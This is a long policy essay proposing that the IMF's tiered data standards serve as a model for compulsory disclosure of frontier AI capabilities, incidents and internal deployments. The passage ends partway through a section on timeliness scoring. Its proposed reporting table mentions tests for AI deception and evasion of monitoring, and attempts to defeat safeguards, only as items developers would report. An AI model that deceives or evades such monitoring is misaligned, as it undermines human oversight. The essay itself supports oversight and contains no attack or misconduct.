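# The IMF's General Data Dissemination System as a Template for Mandatory Disclosure of Frontier AI Capabilities and Incidents

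## The crises of the 1990s and the IMF data standards

The General Data Dissemination System (GDDS) was a voluntary framework of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the organisation of some 190 countries that monitors the world's economies and lends to governments in financial trouble. The IMF started it in 1997 to help countries improve weak statistics. Governments that joined described how they compiled figures such as prices, national income and foreign debt, and set out plans to improve them. A stricter scheme, the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS), had started in 1996 for countries that borrow on international markets. Joining the SDDS is also voluntary, but participants must publish prescribed figures within set deadlines, on dates they have announced in advance. The two schemes and their successors form the IMF data standards.

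The IMF created its data standards after a financial crisis in which lenders, and the IMF itself, had learned too late how weak a government's finances were. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems similarly learn before anyone else what their systems can do and how they go wrong. Judging whether rules like the IMF's could work for compulsory disclosure by these companies requires first understanding the problem the IMF was trying to solve, which was narrower than a general shortage of statistics.

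### Mexico in 1994

In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso and then let it float. Over the following months the currency lost more than half its value, and the pressure spread to other emerging markets, especially Argentina and Brazil.

Before the crisis, the most important figures were Mexico's international reserves and its central bank's balance sheet. Reserves are the foreign currency and similar assets that a central bank can use to buy its own currency and maintain its exchange rate. Their size shows roughly how long a government can keep a promise about that rate. The balance sheet shows, among other things, how much domestic money the bank is creating as reserves fall. Reichmann (2016), in *Progress Through Crises*, a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that both reached the IMF two to three months late. Other monetary figures and data on public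 debt could take even longer. A run on a currency can use up reserves in weeks, so a two-month-old figure may be badly out of date. Both IMF staff and private investors were unprepared when the crisis came.

The IMF's Executive Board, which runs the institution on behalf of its members, drew a lesson about markets as well as about the IMF's own monitoring. It reasoned that investors with good information would react early to bad policy, pushing a government to change course while the problem was still small. If the information came late, they would react all at once. Everything the IMF built afterwards is based on this reasoning, which assumes that readers have money at stake and will act on what they read.

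### Asia in 1997

The crisis that began in Thailand in 1997 also involved reserves, but a late figure was not the trouble. The reported figure was misleading.

A central bank usually defends its currency by buying it with dollars, which visibly shrinks its reserves. The Bank of Thailand increasingly used forward swaps instead, contracts that committed it to deliver foreign currency at a later date. These commitments left its reported reserves intact, but the amount it was still free to spend was falling fast. Like many central banks at the time, it did not publish its forward contracts, and it did not disclose them to the IMF either. IMF officials, who could not see the drop in net reserves, concluded that the danger had passed. Reichmann takes this account from the IMF's historian.

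The other gap concerned short-term debt to foreigners, because nobody knew its full extent. Corporations in Korea, real estate finance companies in Thailand and banks in Indonesia had borrowed foreign currency for short periods and invested it at home for long ones, assuming that their governments would support them. Such a borrower is in trouble if lenders decline to renew the loans or if the home currency falls, because the debt then costs more to repay in that currency.

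Looking back in 1998, the Executive Board distinguished two reasons for the missing data. Governments had been reluctant to provide some figures, such as the liabilities that central banks had set against their reserves. Other figures, such as private short-term debt, were missing because no system existed to compile them in time. A disclosure rule can overcome reluctance, but it cannot supply figures that nobody knows how to collect.

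The IMF had known about the gap in debt figures since the aftermath of the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, when its Board noted that accurate data on short-term debt were generally unavailable. The IMF had begun to collect what it could, country by country, but the gap remained when the Asian crisis began fourteen years after the Board's finding.

### How much the missing data mattered

Reichmann calls data deficiencies a contributing factor in these crises but "not a main cause of any particular crisis". In Mexico, foreign money had poured in for years, imbalances had built up, bank assets had deteriorated in quality, and the government had shifted its borrowing towards shorter maturities and from peso debt to dollar-linked debt. In March 1998 the IMF blamed the Asian crisis on investors' underestimation of risk, overheated economies, pegged exchange rates that invited foreign borrowing,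 weak bank supervision, lending based on connections or government direction and, last on its list, a lack of reliable data. The lack of data kept investors from forming a realistic view and then, once the panic had started, added to the uncertainty.

The Thai case shows the limits of disclosure most clearly. The IMF could see that the exchange rate band was risky without knowing about the forward contracts, and it had advised the authorities to change the band, but they refused. Had the contracts been public, investors would probably have attacked the baht sooner, when the central bank had more reserves left. The crisis might then have been smaller, though nobody can test this. Hidden data seems to have worsened both crises by delaying them and making them more of a surprise.

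The IMF had failed to foresee two crises, which gave it an obvious reason to blame the data it received, so its account deserves some suspicion. But its evaluators did not make that excuse after the global financial crisis that began in 2007. Reichmann recounts that they found the IMF had ignored or misread plenty of data that pointed to trouble, including figures on credit growth, borrowing levels and household finances. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evolution of Data Activities at the IMF* adds that financial innovation had far outpaced financial disclosure, so there were real gaps in the data too. Still, the 2007 crisis is the best evidence that publishing data is not enough, because someone also has to read it and be willing to believe it.

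### From two standards to three tiers

The treaty that governs the IMF gives it no authority to make members publish data, so it could only write standards and invite countries to sign up. Members do have a legal duty to supply certain data to the IMF itself, a duty that the IMF's *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026) treats separately from voluntary publication.

In April 1995 the Interim Committee, the group of ministers and central bank governors who then steered the IMF, asked the Executive Board to work towards standards of this kind, and in October it recommended drawing one up. The work soon split in two because countries that wanted foreign capital needed a standard demanding enough to impress lenders, which many other members could not have met for years. The Board therefore approved the SDDS first, in March 1996 according to the IMF's *Tenth Review of the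 International Monetary Fund’s Data Standards Initiatives* (2022), though Reichmann dates the decision to April. Later that year the IMF opened a public website, the Dissemination Standards Bulletin Board, to show what each subscriber published and how.

The GDDS followed in December 1997. A country that joined had to do four things:

- appoint a national coordinator;
- prepare metadata, meaning descriptions of how it collects, defines, compiles and revises its data;
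- draw up plans for improvement;
- say what help it needed to carry them out.

The GDDS did not require participating countries to publish any statistics. In a report to the United Nations Statistical Commission, the IMF (2000) acknowledged that the GDDS looked much like the SDDS but called it "a very different tool". The SDDS was designed for countries whose statistical systems were basically sound and focused on publishing their data, while the GDDS was designed for countries whose systems were not yet sound and focused on building them. The GDDS also covered population and social data, which the SDDS did not.

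The Asian crisis broke out while the SDDS was still new, and the IMF amended the standard to cover what had been missing. In March 1999 the Board adopted a reserves template that subscribers must fill in every month and publish within a month. It covers both reserve assets and claims that might soon reduce them, including positions in derivatives such as Thailand's forward swaps. Central banks had resisted because they wanted to keep their interventions in currency markets confidential and feared that weekly figures would unsettle those markets. They also opposed detailed publication of which currencies they held. The Board encouraged weekly publication of the full template but did not require it. Subscribers had until March 2000 to comply.

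The IMF took longer to set a standard for external debt than for reserves. It told the Commission that the need was just as urgent but the practical problems were harder. Staff were still surveying national practice almost a year after the Board had settled the reserves template. The eventual rule required quarterly figures on the debt of governments, central banks, commercial banks and other borrowers, published within one quarter. Countries that first had to build a collection system had a transition period.

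In 2012, after the global financial crisis, the IMF added a top tier, the SDDS Plus, for countries whose financial sectors are large and connected enough to harm other countries. In 2015 it replaced the GDDS with the enhanced GDDS, or e-GDDS. The IMF's *Enhanced General Data Dissemination System*, a leaflet for member countries, describes the change as a new emphasis on publication. Participants now follow a release schedule and publish their data on a standard web page, the National Summary Data Page, that people and machines can read. The e-GDDS still encourages publication rather than requiring it. It has 15 encouraged data categories, while the SDDS has 19 required ones and the SDDS Plus has 28.

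### Who takes part

Nearly every IMF member belongs to one of the tiers. The Tenth Review compares tier membership at the time of the 2015 reform with that almost seven years later.

| | May 2015 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GDDS, later e-GDDS | 113 | 111 |
| of these, publishing data on a national page | no such page yet | 68 |
| SDDS | 63 | 50 |
| SDDS Plus | 8 | 27 |
| All participants | 184 | 188 |
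| IMF members outside the standards | 8 | 7 |

The SDDS shrank because nineteen of its subscribers moved up to the SDDS Plus while only six countries joined it from the tier below. The seven IMF members outside the data standards in January 2022 included Eritrea and South Sudan, but also New Zealand, which was then preparing to subscribe to the SDDS.

The GDDS, in the first row, was by far the largest tier in 2015, with 113 countries, but in almost eighteen years it had never required any participant to publish data. Many published statistics through other channels, but membership did not guarantee it. Reichmann judges the results mixed: most of the countries the IMF had in mind joined and some made real progress, but quality problems largely persisted and publication remained weak. Within seven years of the IMF asking for the data themselves, 68 countries were publishing them on a national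 page. The IMF also gave many of these countries technical help, so this result cannot be credited to the rule change alone. Anyone who uses the GDDS as a model for compulsory disclosure is using the tier that demanded the least. The binding features that people tend to associate with it, the required categories and the announced dates, come from the SDDS.

Growth since then has been slow. At the end of 2022, the e-GDDS had 112 participants, of which 73 published data (IMF, 2023). Over half of the rest were fragile states. Somalia, which was outside the standards in January 2022, now publishes 11 of the 15 e-GDDS categories, according to the IMF's *Data for Decisions Fund Progress Report* (2026). The IMF's *Mauritius Adheres to the International Monetary Fund’s Special Data Dissemination Standard Plus* (2026) announced in March that Mauritius had become the 32nd country, and the first in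 Africa, to join the SDDS Plus, the highest tier.

The rules have not changed since 2022, when the Executive Board agreed to hold the next review in about five years, around 2027, although some directors wanted it in 2025. The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2026 Work Program* (2025), which sets out the Board's policy agenda up to April 2026, does not mention an Eleventh Review, and none appears to have taken place.

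### Frontier AI and the question of transfer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and its developer is the company that makes it. Developers run capability evaluations to learn what a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. Testers may place the model in a mock computer network and record whether it manages to break in, or give it laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of trained biologists. Third-party evaluators, which are private or governmental bodies outside the developer, also run some of these tests or review the developer's claims. The developer usually describes the model and its results in a model report, often called a system card or model card. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, often before or without a public release, when outsiders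 may not know that the model exists.

An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, such as a model that handles customer records sending them to a stranger. If a filter blocks the message, the event is a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not. Evaluations and incidents call for different kinds of reporting because a developer can schedule and repeat an evaluation, much as a statistical office compiles consumer prices every month, but can't predict when an incident will happen.

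Nobody appears to have published a proposal to model AI disclosure on the IMF data standards. The analysis below that applies IMF rules to AI developers is therefore original, except for suggestions attributed to named authors.

Both failures that the Board identified after the Asian crisis have plausible counterparts in AI. A developer can report a true test score that misleads, as Thailand's reported reserves did, for example by testing a model without the tools its users will later give it. There may also be no reliable way yet to measure some of what the public would most like to know about a model, such as how it will behave when it has real power to do damage, just as there was none for private short-term debt in 1997.

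The IMF can only invite sovereign states to publish data, while a government can compel a company within its jurisdiction. A compulsory scheme for AI could thus go further than the IMF ever did, but it would have to work on companies that had not chosen to join and might prefer to disclose nothing. The questions are then which parts of the IMF's design carry over to frontier AI, and whether they would bind the developers with the most to hide.

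## What must be reported, and by whom

Each IMF data standard centres on a table. Each row covers one category of data, such as external debt, and specifies its components, periodicity and timeliness. Components are the figures a country gives in that category, periodicity is how often it compiles them, and timeliness is how long after the end of a period it may take to publish them. Statistical offices can use the table to see what to produce, and outsiders can check a country's data page against it to see what is missing.

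The five rows below come from the IMF's decision *The Enhanced General Data Dissemination System*, which governs the entry tier. The table also includes SDDS timeliness for comparison. The last column shows what share of the e-GDDS countries with a national data page published each category in December 2021, according to the IMF's Tenth Review.

| Category | Components | Periodicity | Timeliness, e-GDDS | Timeliness, SDDS | Share publishing |
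|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | GDP in current prices and in volume | Quarterly | 1 quarter | 1 quarter | 100% |
| Consumer prices | The index | Monthly | 2 months | 1 month | 100% |
| Official reserves | Gross reserve assets | Monthly | 1 month | 1 week | 93% |
| External debt | Public debt by maturity and main creditors; private debt by maturity | Quarterly | 2 quarters | 1 quarter | 75% |
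| General government operations | Revenue, expense, balances and financing | Annual | 3 quarters | 2 quarters | 29% |

For these rows, the stricter standard mostly requires the same kinds of figures sooner. The external debt row now includes short-term private debt, which nobody had figures for in 1997. The emptiest row is general government operations, which requires a country to add up the accounts of its central government, provinces and municipalities. IMF staff regard it as one of the main obstacles to moving up a tier.

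For each part of the economy, the SDDS also has both a comprehensive account, such as the national accounts, and quicker data that track it, such as a monthly index of industrial production. Readers can use the quicker data to follow the economy between the slower, comprehensive releases. The remaining categories include consumer prices, interest rates, exchange rates, the labour market and debt.

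### Prescribed, encouraged and exempt

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Key IMF Databases and Data Initiatives* distinguishes prescribed data, which are essential for economic analysis and mandatory for SDDS subscribers, from encouraged data, which would make a country's economy more transparent. All data in the e-GDDS are encouraged, and participants promise only their "best efforts".

Encouraged disclosures can also become mandatory later. The SDDS long encouraged quarterly figures on a country's foreign assets and liabilities while requiring only annual ones, then made the quarterly figures mandatory from September 2014. The SDDS encourages countries to report indicators of banks' financial health, and the SDDS Plus requires it. The categories the Executive Board added in 2022 were all encouraged rather than required, though some directors wanted the next review to consider making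 them mandatory.

The SDDS relaxes its requirements in two ways. First, it marks certain categories and components "as relevant". For example, a country without a stock market need not publish a share price index. Under the SDDS decision, annexed to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996) and last amended in 2022, IMF staff judge what is relevant, and the exemption ends once the market exists.

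The other relief lets countries publish some data less often or later. A country may publish its national accounts or balance of payments late if the data that track them are on time. It may also choose two other categories to publish less often or later than the rule requires, usually by no more than one period. It may not choose reserves or external debt, the two subjects central to the crises of the 1990s. Of the 50 subscribers in January 2022, 13 used none of this flexibility, and the rest used it most for government accounts and production indices.

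### How a country moves up

The SDDS adds four categories to the e-GDDS's 15: production, the labour market, producer prices, and a template for reporting reserves and the claims against them. The SDDS Plus adds nine more. Most concern the financial system, including the balance sheets of each sector of the economy, debt securities and cross-border investment. A country can join the SDDS Plus once it has five of the nine in place and a plan to complete the rest within five years.

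For one of the nine, countries in the SDDS Plus must tell the IMF which currencies make up their reserves, but they don't have to publish the figures. Central banks had resisted giving the public such detail, and confidential reporting let the IMF get the data anyway.

Inside the e-GDDS, the IMF marks out smaller steps. A country with fewer than 10 of the 15 categories is at the first baseline, and one with 10 to 14 is at the second. Three thresholds follow:

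- At threshold one, the country publishes all 15 categories on its national page, but some fall short of the recommended detail, frequency or speed.
- At threshold two, all 15 meet the recommendations.
- At threshold three, all 15 meet or exceed them, and the country keeps to a release calendar.

The IMF placed every GDDS participant in the baseline when the new system began. By January 2022 only nine participants had reached any of the thresholds. Most of the countries with a data page published 10 to 14 categories of data.

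In these steps, staff check whether the figures are there, how much they cover and when they appeared. They don't check accuracy, which remains the country's responsibility. A government that publishes a poor price index on time can therefore sit in a higher tier than one that publishes a good index late. The public might well misread an AI developer's tier in the same way, taking a high tier to mean that the model is safe or the test results are sound, when it means only that the developer reported a lot.

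### A table for AI developers

Developers of frontier models already report on some of these subjects, but each decides for itself what counts as a worrying result. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. The scores measure written commitments, not practice, and low scores are perhaps natural in such a young field. But readers can't compare two developers' statements that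 a model is below their "high" threshold when each developer sets its own. A common table would have to fix the components centrally, as the IMF does.

The table below is an original proposal, apart from the internal deployment items. The basic tier covers every developer above a low size threshold, the middle tier covers developers whose models show real ability in a dangerous field, and the frontier tier covers developers whose best model, released or not, is among the most capable.

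| Category | Components | Basic tier | Middle tier | Frontier tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability | Success rates on set hacking tasks, with the tools users will have | Short screening test prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed |
| Biology and chemistry | Scores on laboratory problems; how much the model helps novices | Short screening test prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed, details to the regulator only |
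| AI research | Scores on research tasks; share of the developer's own research done by AI | Encouraged | Scores prescribed | Both prescribed, details to the regulator only |
| Autonomy | Length of task completed without help; results of tests for deception and evasion of monitoring | Encouraged | Prescribed | Prescribed |
| Safeguards | Protections in place; results of attempts to defeat them | Encouraged | Prescribed | Prescribed, open weaknesses to the regulator only |
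| Internal deployment | Tasks, degree of supervision, human review, lead over public models | Encouraged | Encouraged | Prescribed |
| Incident counts | Number of incidents by type and severity | Prescribed | Prescribed | Prescribed |

All developers must report incident counts, because a small developer's product can also do harm and counting incidents takes little work compared with testing. Only frontier developers must report internal deployment, because the gap between what a company uses and what the public can see matters most at the frontier.

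The IMF's division of data into slow and quick layers suits the capability rows. In one kind of biological evaluation that the Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the central steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates. Such a trial takes time and people. An automated set of laboratory questions is a weaker measure, but a developer could run it on every new version, much as a production index tracks GDP. The trial could then come later, and readers would still have some information in the meantime.

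The qualifier "as relevant" needs more care, because a developer might call the autonomy row irrelevant on the grounds that it sells a chatbot, even though customers have connected the chatbot to tools that let it act by itself. The IMF's rule suggests that the regulator should decide whether a row is relevant, and that an exemption should end as soon as people use the model in the way the row covers. The cyber and biology rows should allow no flexibility, just as the IMF allows none for reserves and external debt.

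A fixed list will miss some risks, however it is worded. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on looking for risks not already on their lists, and the IMF's table had no row for forward swaps until after Thailand's crisis. Encouraged categories help somewhat, because a regulator can add one for a suspected danger before anyone has settled how to measure it.

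### What to report about internal deployment

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed proposal for the internal deployment row. It starts from a gap in existing rules. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used their models, but neither specifies which facts to report.

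They count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning those that shape the developer's research, training or core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. If the definition depended on release status, the reports would no longer cover a model once it went on sale, even though it might still be writing the code that trains its successor.

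The proposed questions fall into four groups:

- *Capabilities.* How does the model relate to public ones, and where is it well ahead of them? How does it score on a few tests of AI research? What share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it?
- *Usage.* Which tasks does it perform, and does it typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
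- *Safety mitigations.* What monitoring and controls are in place, and how has the developer tried to defeat them? How does the model score on tests of misaligned behaviour?
- *Governance.* Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and what will the company do if the model behaves in a worrying way?

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

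Because companies will object to the full list, Charnock and colleagues pick four items that they think offer much benefit for little burden. These are the behaviours the developer watches for and its planned responses, how the model's abilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of training changes that an expert reviews. The first three are descriptions and only the last is a number, so a scheme that began with this short list would have the same weakness as the original GDDS. The share of computing that goes to internal models would be a more useful addition, since it can be compared from one quarter to the next.

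At least one company has shown that developers can produce such figures. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a set of public measures (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, and includes a snapshot of the company's own numbers. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every computing job by type and publish the totals. In their illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's computing in ordinary times and 20% under an agreed slowdown.

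The totals depend on how the company separates capabilities research from everything else, and Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to that question. National accountants had the same trouble deciding what counts as investment and solved it with shared definitions, which AI developers do not have yet.

Some of the most useful evidence may never be fit for publication. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company let it state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so because the information could speed up other developers. That concern is fair, but it also gives the company a convenient reason to withhold evidence. A disclosure rule could follow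 the SDDS Plus's treatment of reserve currencies, under which the developer would report the figures to the regulator in a fixed form and the public would learn that it had done so.

### Tests that expire

The IMF can go years without revising a row of its table because the methods behind it change slowly. Countries compile GDP according to an international manual, the System of National Accounts, and the SDDS still refers to the 2008 edition. Countries can also still report government finances under the SDDS using a manual from 1986.

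AI tests become outdated sooner. When the research group Epoch AI released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which left little room to measure further progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce research results, on which systems went from about 20% to the ceiling in fifteen months. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure without writing new ones. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even the two research tests they name as examples may be near their limit.

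If a rule named particular tests, scores on them would therefore soon be near 100%. Such scores would show that models had passed a certain level, but not how far beyond it they were.

One remedy is an anchor, a measure that stays the same for years as other tests are replaced. OpenAI has published one for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. It measures how well each model predicts a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nobody could have seen this acceleration if OpenAI had changed the dataset during that period.

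But this anchor measures a model only after the first stage of its training. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Other developers also presumably cannot run their models on OpenAI's private code. A regulator would need its own anchor, kept secret so that no one could train on it. It would need a separate one for each dangerous field, since skill at predicting code reveals little about pathogens.

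Linked scales are more flexible. Statistical offices face a mild form of the problem when shoppers' habits change and the basket of goods in a price index goes out of date. They price the old and new baskets together for a while and join the two series. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does something comparable for AI tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* outlines. It places models and tests on a single scale. In the usual form, a model's expected score on a test is

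score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty.

Suppose a is 1 and an old test has difficulty 0. A model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. If the same model scores 27% on a new test, the new test has a difficulty of 3. A later model that scores 73% on the new test then has a capability of 4. It would score 98% on the old test, too close to the ceiling to distinguish it from stronger models. The method works as long as some models take both tests, so a regulator would need to run a replacement test alongside the old one before retiring it.

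Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no capability index has a true unit. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of heat, but nothing guarantees that a step from 2 to 3 on a capability index is as large as a step from 3 to 4. This is a strong objection to claims about how fast capabilities are improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so the choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to be accelerating. The objection matters less for sorting developers into tiers, which requires only that stronger models score higher than weaker ones.

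Imprecise scores are a problem for tiers too. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal line were 155, its developer and the regulator could argue about which side the model was on. A general index would also hide what a safety regulator most wants to know, since a model could have a middling overall score and an alarming one in biology, so each field in the table would need its own linked scale.

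The remaining remedy is to schedule revisions. The IMF's last two reviews of its standards came almost seven years apart, long enough for several successive tests like FrontierMath's Tier 4 to have become obsolete. For AI, the law could fix the categories while a technical body replaced the tests each year, or whenever the best score on one passed, say, 80%. The SDDS already requires countries to give advance notice of major changes in method. With such notice and overlapping tests, the capability rows could work, though they would need upkeep that no statistical office has to do for GDP.

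### Who would have to report

IMF members choose their own tier and can join the SDDS Plus or stay out regardless of the size of their banks. In January 2022, half of the 32 jurisdictions whose financial sectors the IMF considers most important had joined. North Macedonia had also joined, but China, the United Kingdom and Singapore had not. AI developers would probably sort themselves in a similar way if they could choose, so a compulsory scheme has to assign the tiers.

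The IMF's tiers also depend on a country's ability to report, with the lightest requirements for countries with the weakest statistical systems. For AI, the reason for tiers is that some models are more dangerous than others. Fortunately, the developers of the most capable models are also the best able to test them.

Current laws mostly use computing power to decide which developers they cover. Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heavier duties apply if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability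 is hard to establish, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 weakens the higher of these thresholds. Most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported, and some of them advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training and calls the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply to the post notes that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

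If even one did, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under California's law. But the law uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so its duties for each new frontier model would not apply to most of the company's 2026 releases. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would meet the European presumption but not the Californian definition. The immediate harm may be small because the large developers generally publish test results at release anyway, but a compulsory rule is meant to bind developers that would rather not publish them.

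Lowering the computing threshold would help for a time. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in one year would take about 10^25 two years later, so any fixed threshold would keep going out of date. A revenue threshold could miss a well-funded laboratory that builds a powerful model before it sells anything. The rule is meant to cover the most capable models, but a regulator cannot rely on capability alone, because nobody knows a model's capability until someone has tested it.

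The three-tier table avoids this problem by using the tests in sequence. A developer that crossed a low threshold, such as 10^25 operations or a modest level of revenue, would enter the basic tier and have to run the short screening tests. The results would determine whether it moved up a tier. The low threshold would still need regular revision, but a mistake in setting it would mean a few days of testing for a harmless developer, whereas a mistake in a single high threshold could leave a dangerous model unreported.

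The tests would have to cover unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If Anthropic's tier had depended on released models, it would have been based on Fable 5.2 rather than the stronger November model.

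## Release dates and deadlines

The deadlines in the IMF's table still leave governments some choice about when to publish. A government with a month to publish its consumer prices could release a good figure after ten days and hold a bad one until the thirtieth day. The IMF removes most of this choice with the advance release calendar, a public list of the dates on which a country will publish its data.

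### How a release calendar works

Each SDDS subscriber sends the IMF a calendar of release dates for every required data category, covering the current month and at least the next three. The IMF posts the calendars on its website. Some countries plan further ahead. Bank Indonesia's *Advanced Release Calendar (ARC) 2026* covers the whole year and gives the date of each release and the period the figures describe. For example, one monthly series comes out on 5 January with figures for December, on 2 February with figures for January, and so on until 1 December.

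Statistical offices don't always know the exact day so far ahead. The IMF's 2007 guide for subscribers lets them give a window of up to five working days or a "no later than" date instead, as long as neither runs past the permitted deadline. For a figure due by 30 April, a calendar issued in January could give 15 April, 15 to 19 April, or no later than 30 April. A country that chose one of the vaguer forms then had to name the exact day by the end of the working week before the release. Until 2017, it could skip this step for up to two data categories. Figures published daily, such as exchange rates, need no calendar.

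IMF software then reads the actual release date from the country's data page and compares it with both the deadline and the announced date. The first comparison tests timeliness and the second tests punctuality, meaning whether a figure appears on its announced day. A country that has 30 days to publish, announces day 20 and publishes on day 25 is timely but not punctual.

A country that expects to miss a date can explain why in a notice beside the calendar. After a natural disaster, a war or a similar emergency, IMF staff can excuse the delay, but under the IMF's current rules the country must still post an explanation and a revised calendar.

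After a US government shutdown in 2013, *Census Bureau Announces Revised Calendar for Economic Programs* (Census Bureau, 2013) listed the old and new release dates side by side. Retail sales for September moved from 14 to 20 November, and revised data on building permits moved from 25 October to 26 November, a delay of 32 days. Readers could work out each delay because they knew the original date. Without a calendar, they could not have told whether a release was late until the legal deadline had passed.

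A fixed date therefore stops the government from timing bad news to suit itself. The government can still break its promise to publish, but if it does, everyone can see that something is missing.

### Who sees the figures first

An announced release date is less useful if some people get the numbers the day before. SDDS subscribers must release data to everyone at the same time, on a page that requires no payment or password. This rule is difficult to apply to governments, because a finance minister may want to prepare a response before markets react. Some countries don't let anyone outside the statistical office see figures early, while others think such a ban would slow policy.

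The IMF requires each country to disclose which officials outside the statistical office see the data early, and when, rather than choosing between these practices. The IMF guide includes a sample notice naming the head of government, the central bank governor and the finance minister, who receive advance copies no more than 48 hours before release. Ministers may comment on the figures, but readers must be able to tell their comments from the statisticians' work, so a minister might issue a separate statement under the ministry's letterhead. The e-GDDS recommends the same measures but does not make them binding.

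AI companies often publish test results during a marketing campaign. In one week in early September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*). OpenAI described its model as "moving into the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence), and Meta taunted Google with "gemini who?" Most models come with test results, safety documents or both, but Campsie and colleagues found these hard to compare because the companies test different things or run the same test in different ways.

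A rule based on the one for ministers would let companies keep promoting their models, but not in the model report. It would also be easy to require developers to list the investors, customers and officials who saw evaluation results before publication, and how early they saw them. But one of the IMF's exemptions would have to be dropped. It allows a private organisation that produces a required series not to release the figures to everyone at once or disclose who saw them early. Nearly all frontier AI developers are private companies, so the same exemption would cover almost all of them.

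### How late countries are

Quast (2025), in *Behind Schedule?*, measured how well countries keep to the permitted deadlines. Quast, an IMF economist, used the IMF's annual compliance reports to build a monthly index for 78 economies in the SDDS and SDDS Plus from 2006 to 2023. Each release gets a score:

score = 100 × (L + d) / L

L is the permitted lag in days, and d is the delay beyond it. The formula uses a plus sign because the IMF's reports record late days as negative numbers, so d is −6 for a release six days late. The score falls linearly from 100 for an on-time release to 0 for one whose delay equals the permitted lag, and stays at 0 for longer delays. Data missing from the country's page also score 0. Early releases earn nothing extra, so the index gives statistical offices no reason to sacrifice accuracy for speed.

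The same delay lowers a score more when the permitted lag is shorter. A week's delay reduces the score for official reserves, which have a 7-day limit, to 0. It lowers the score for consumer prices, which have a 30-day limit, by 23 points, and the score for national accounts, which have a 90-day limit, by 8.

A regulator could use the same formula for AI developers. Suppose a developer must publish a report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and its four reports for the year arrive as follows:

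| Report | Days late | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Second quarter | 6 | −6 | 80 |
| Third quarter | 15 | −15 | 50 |
| Fourth quarter | 40 | −40 | 0 |

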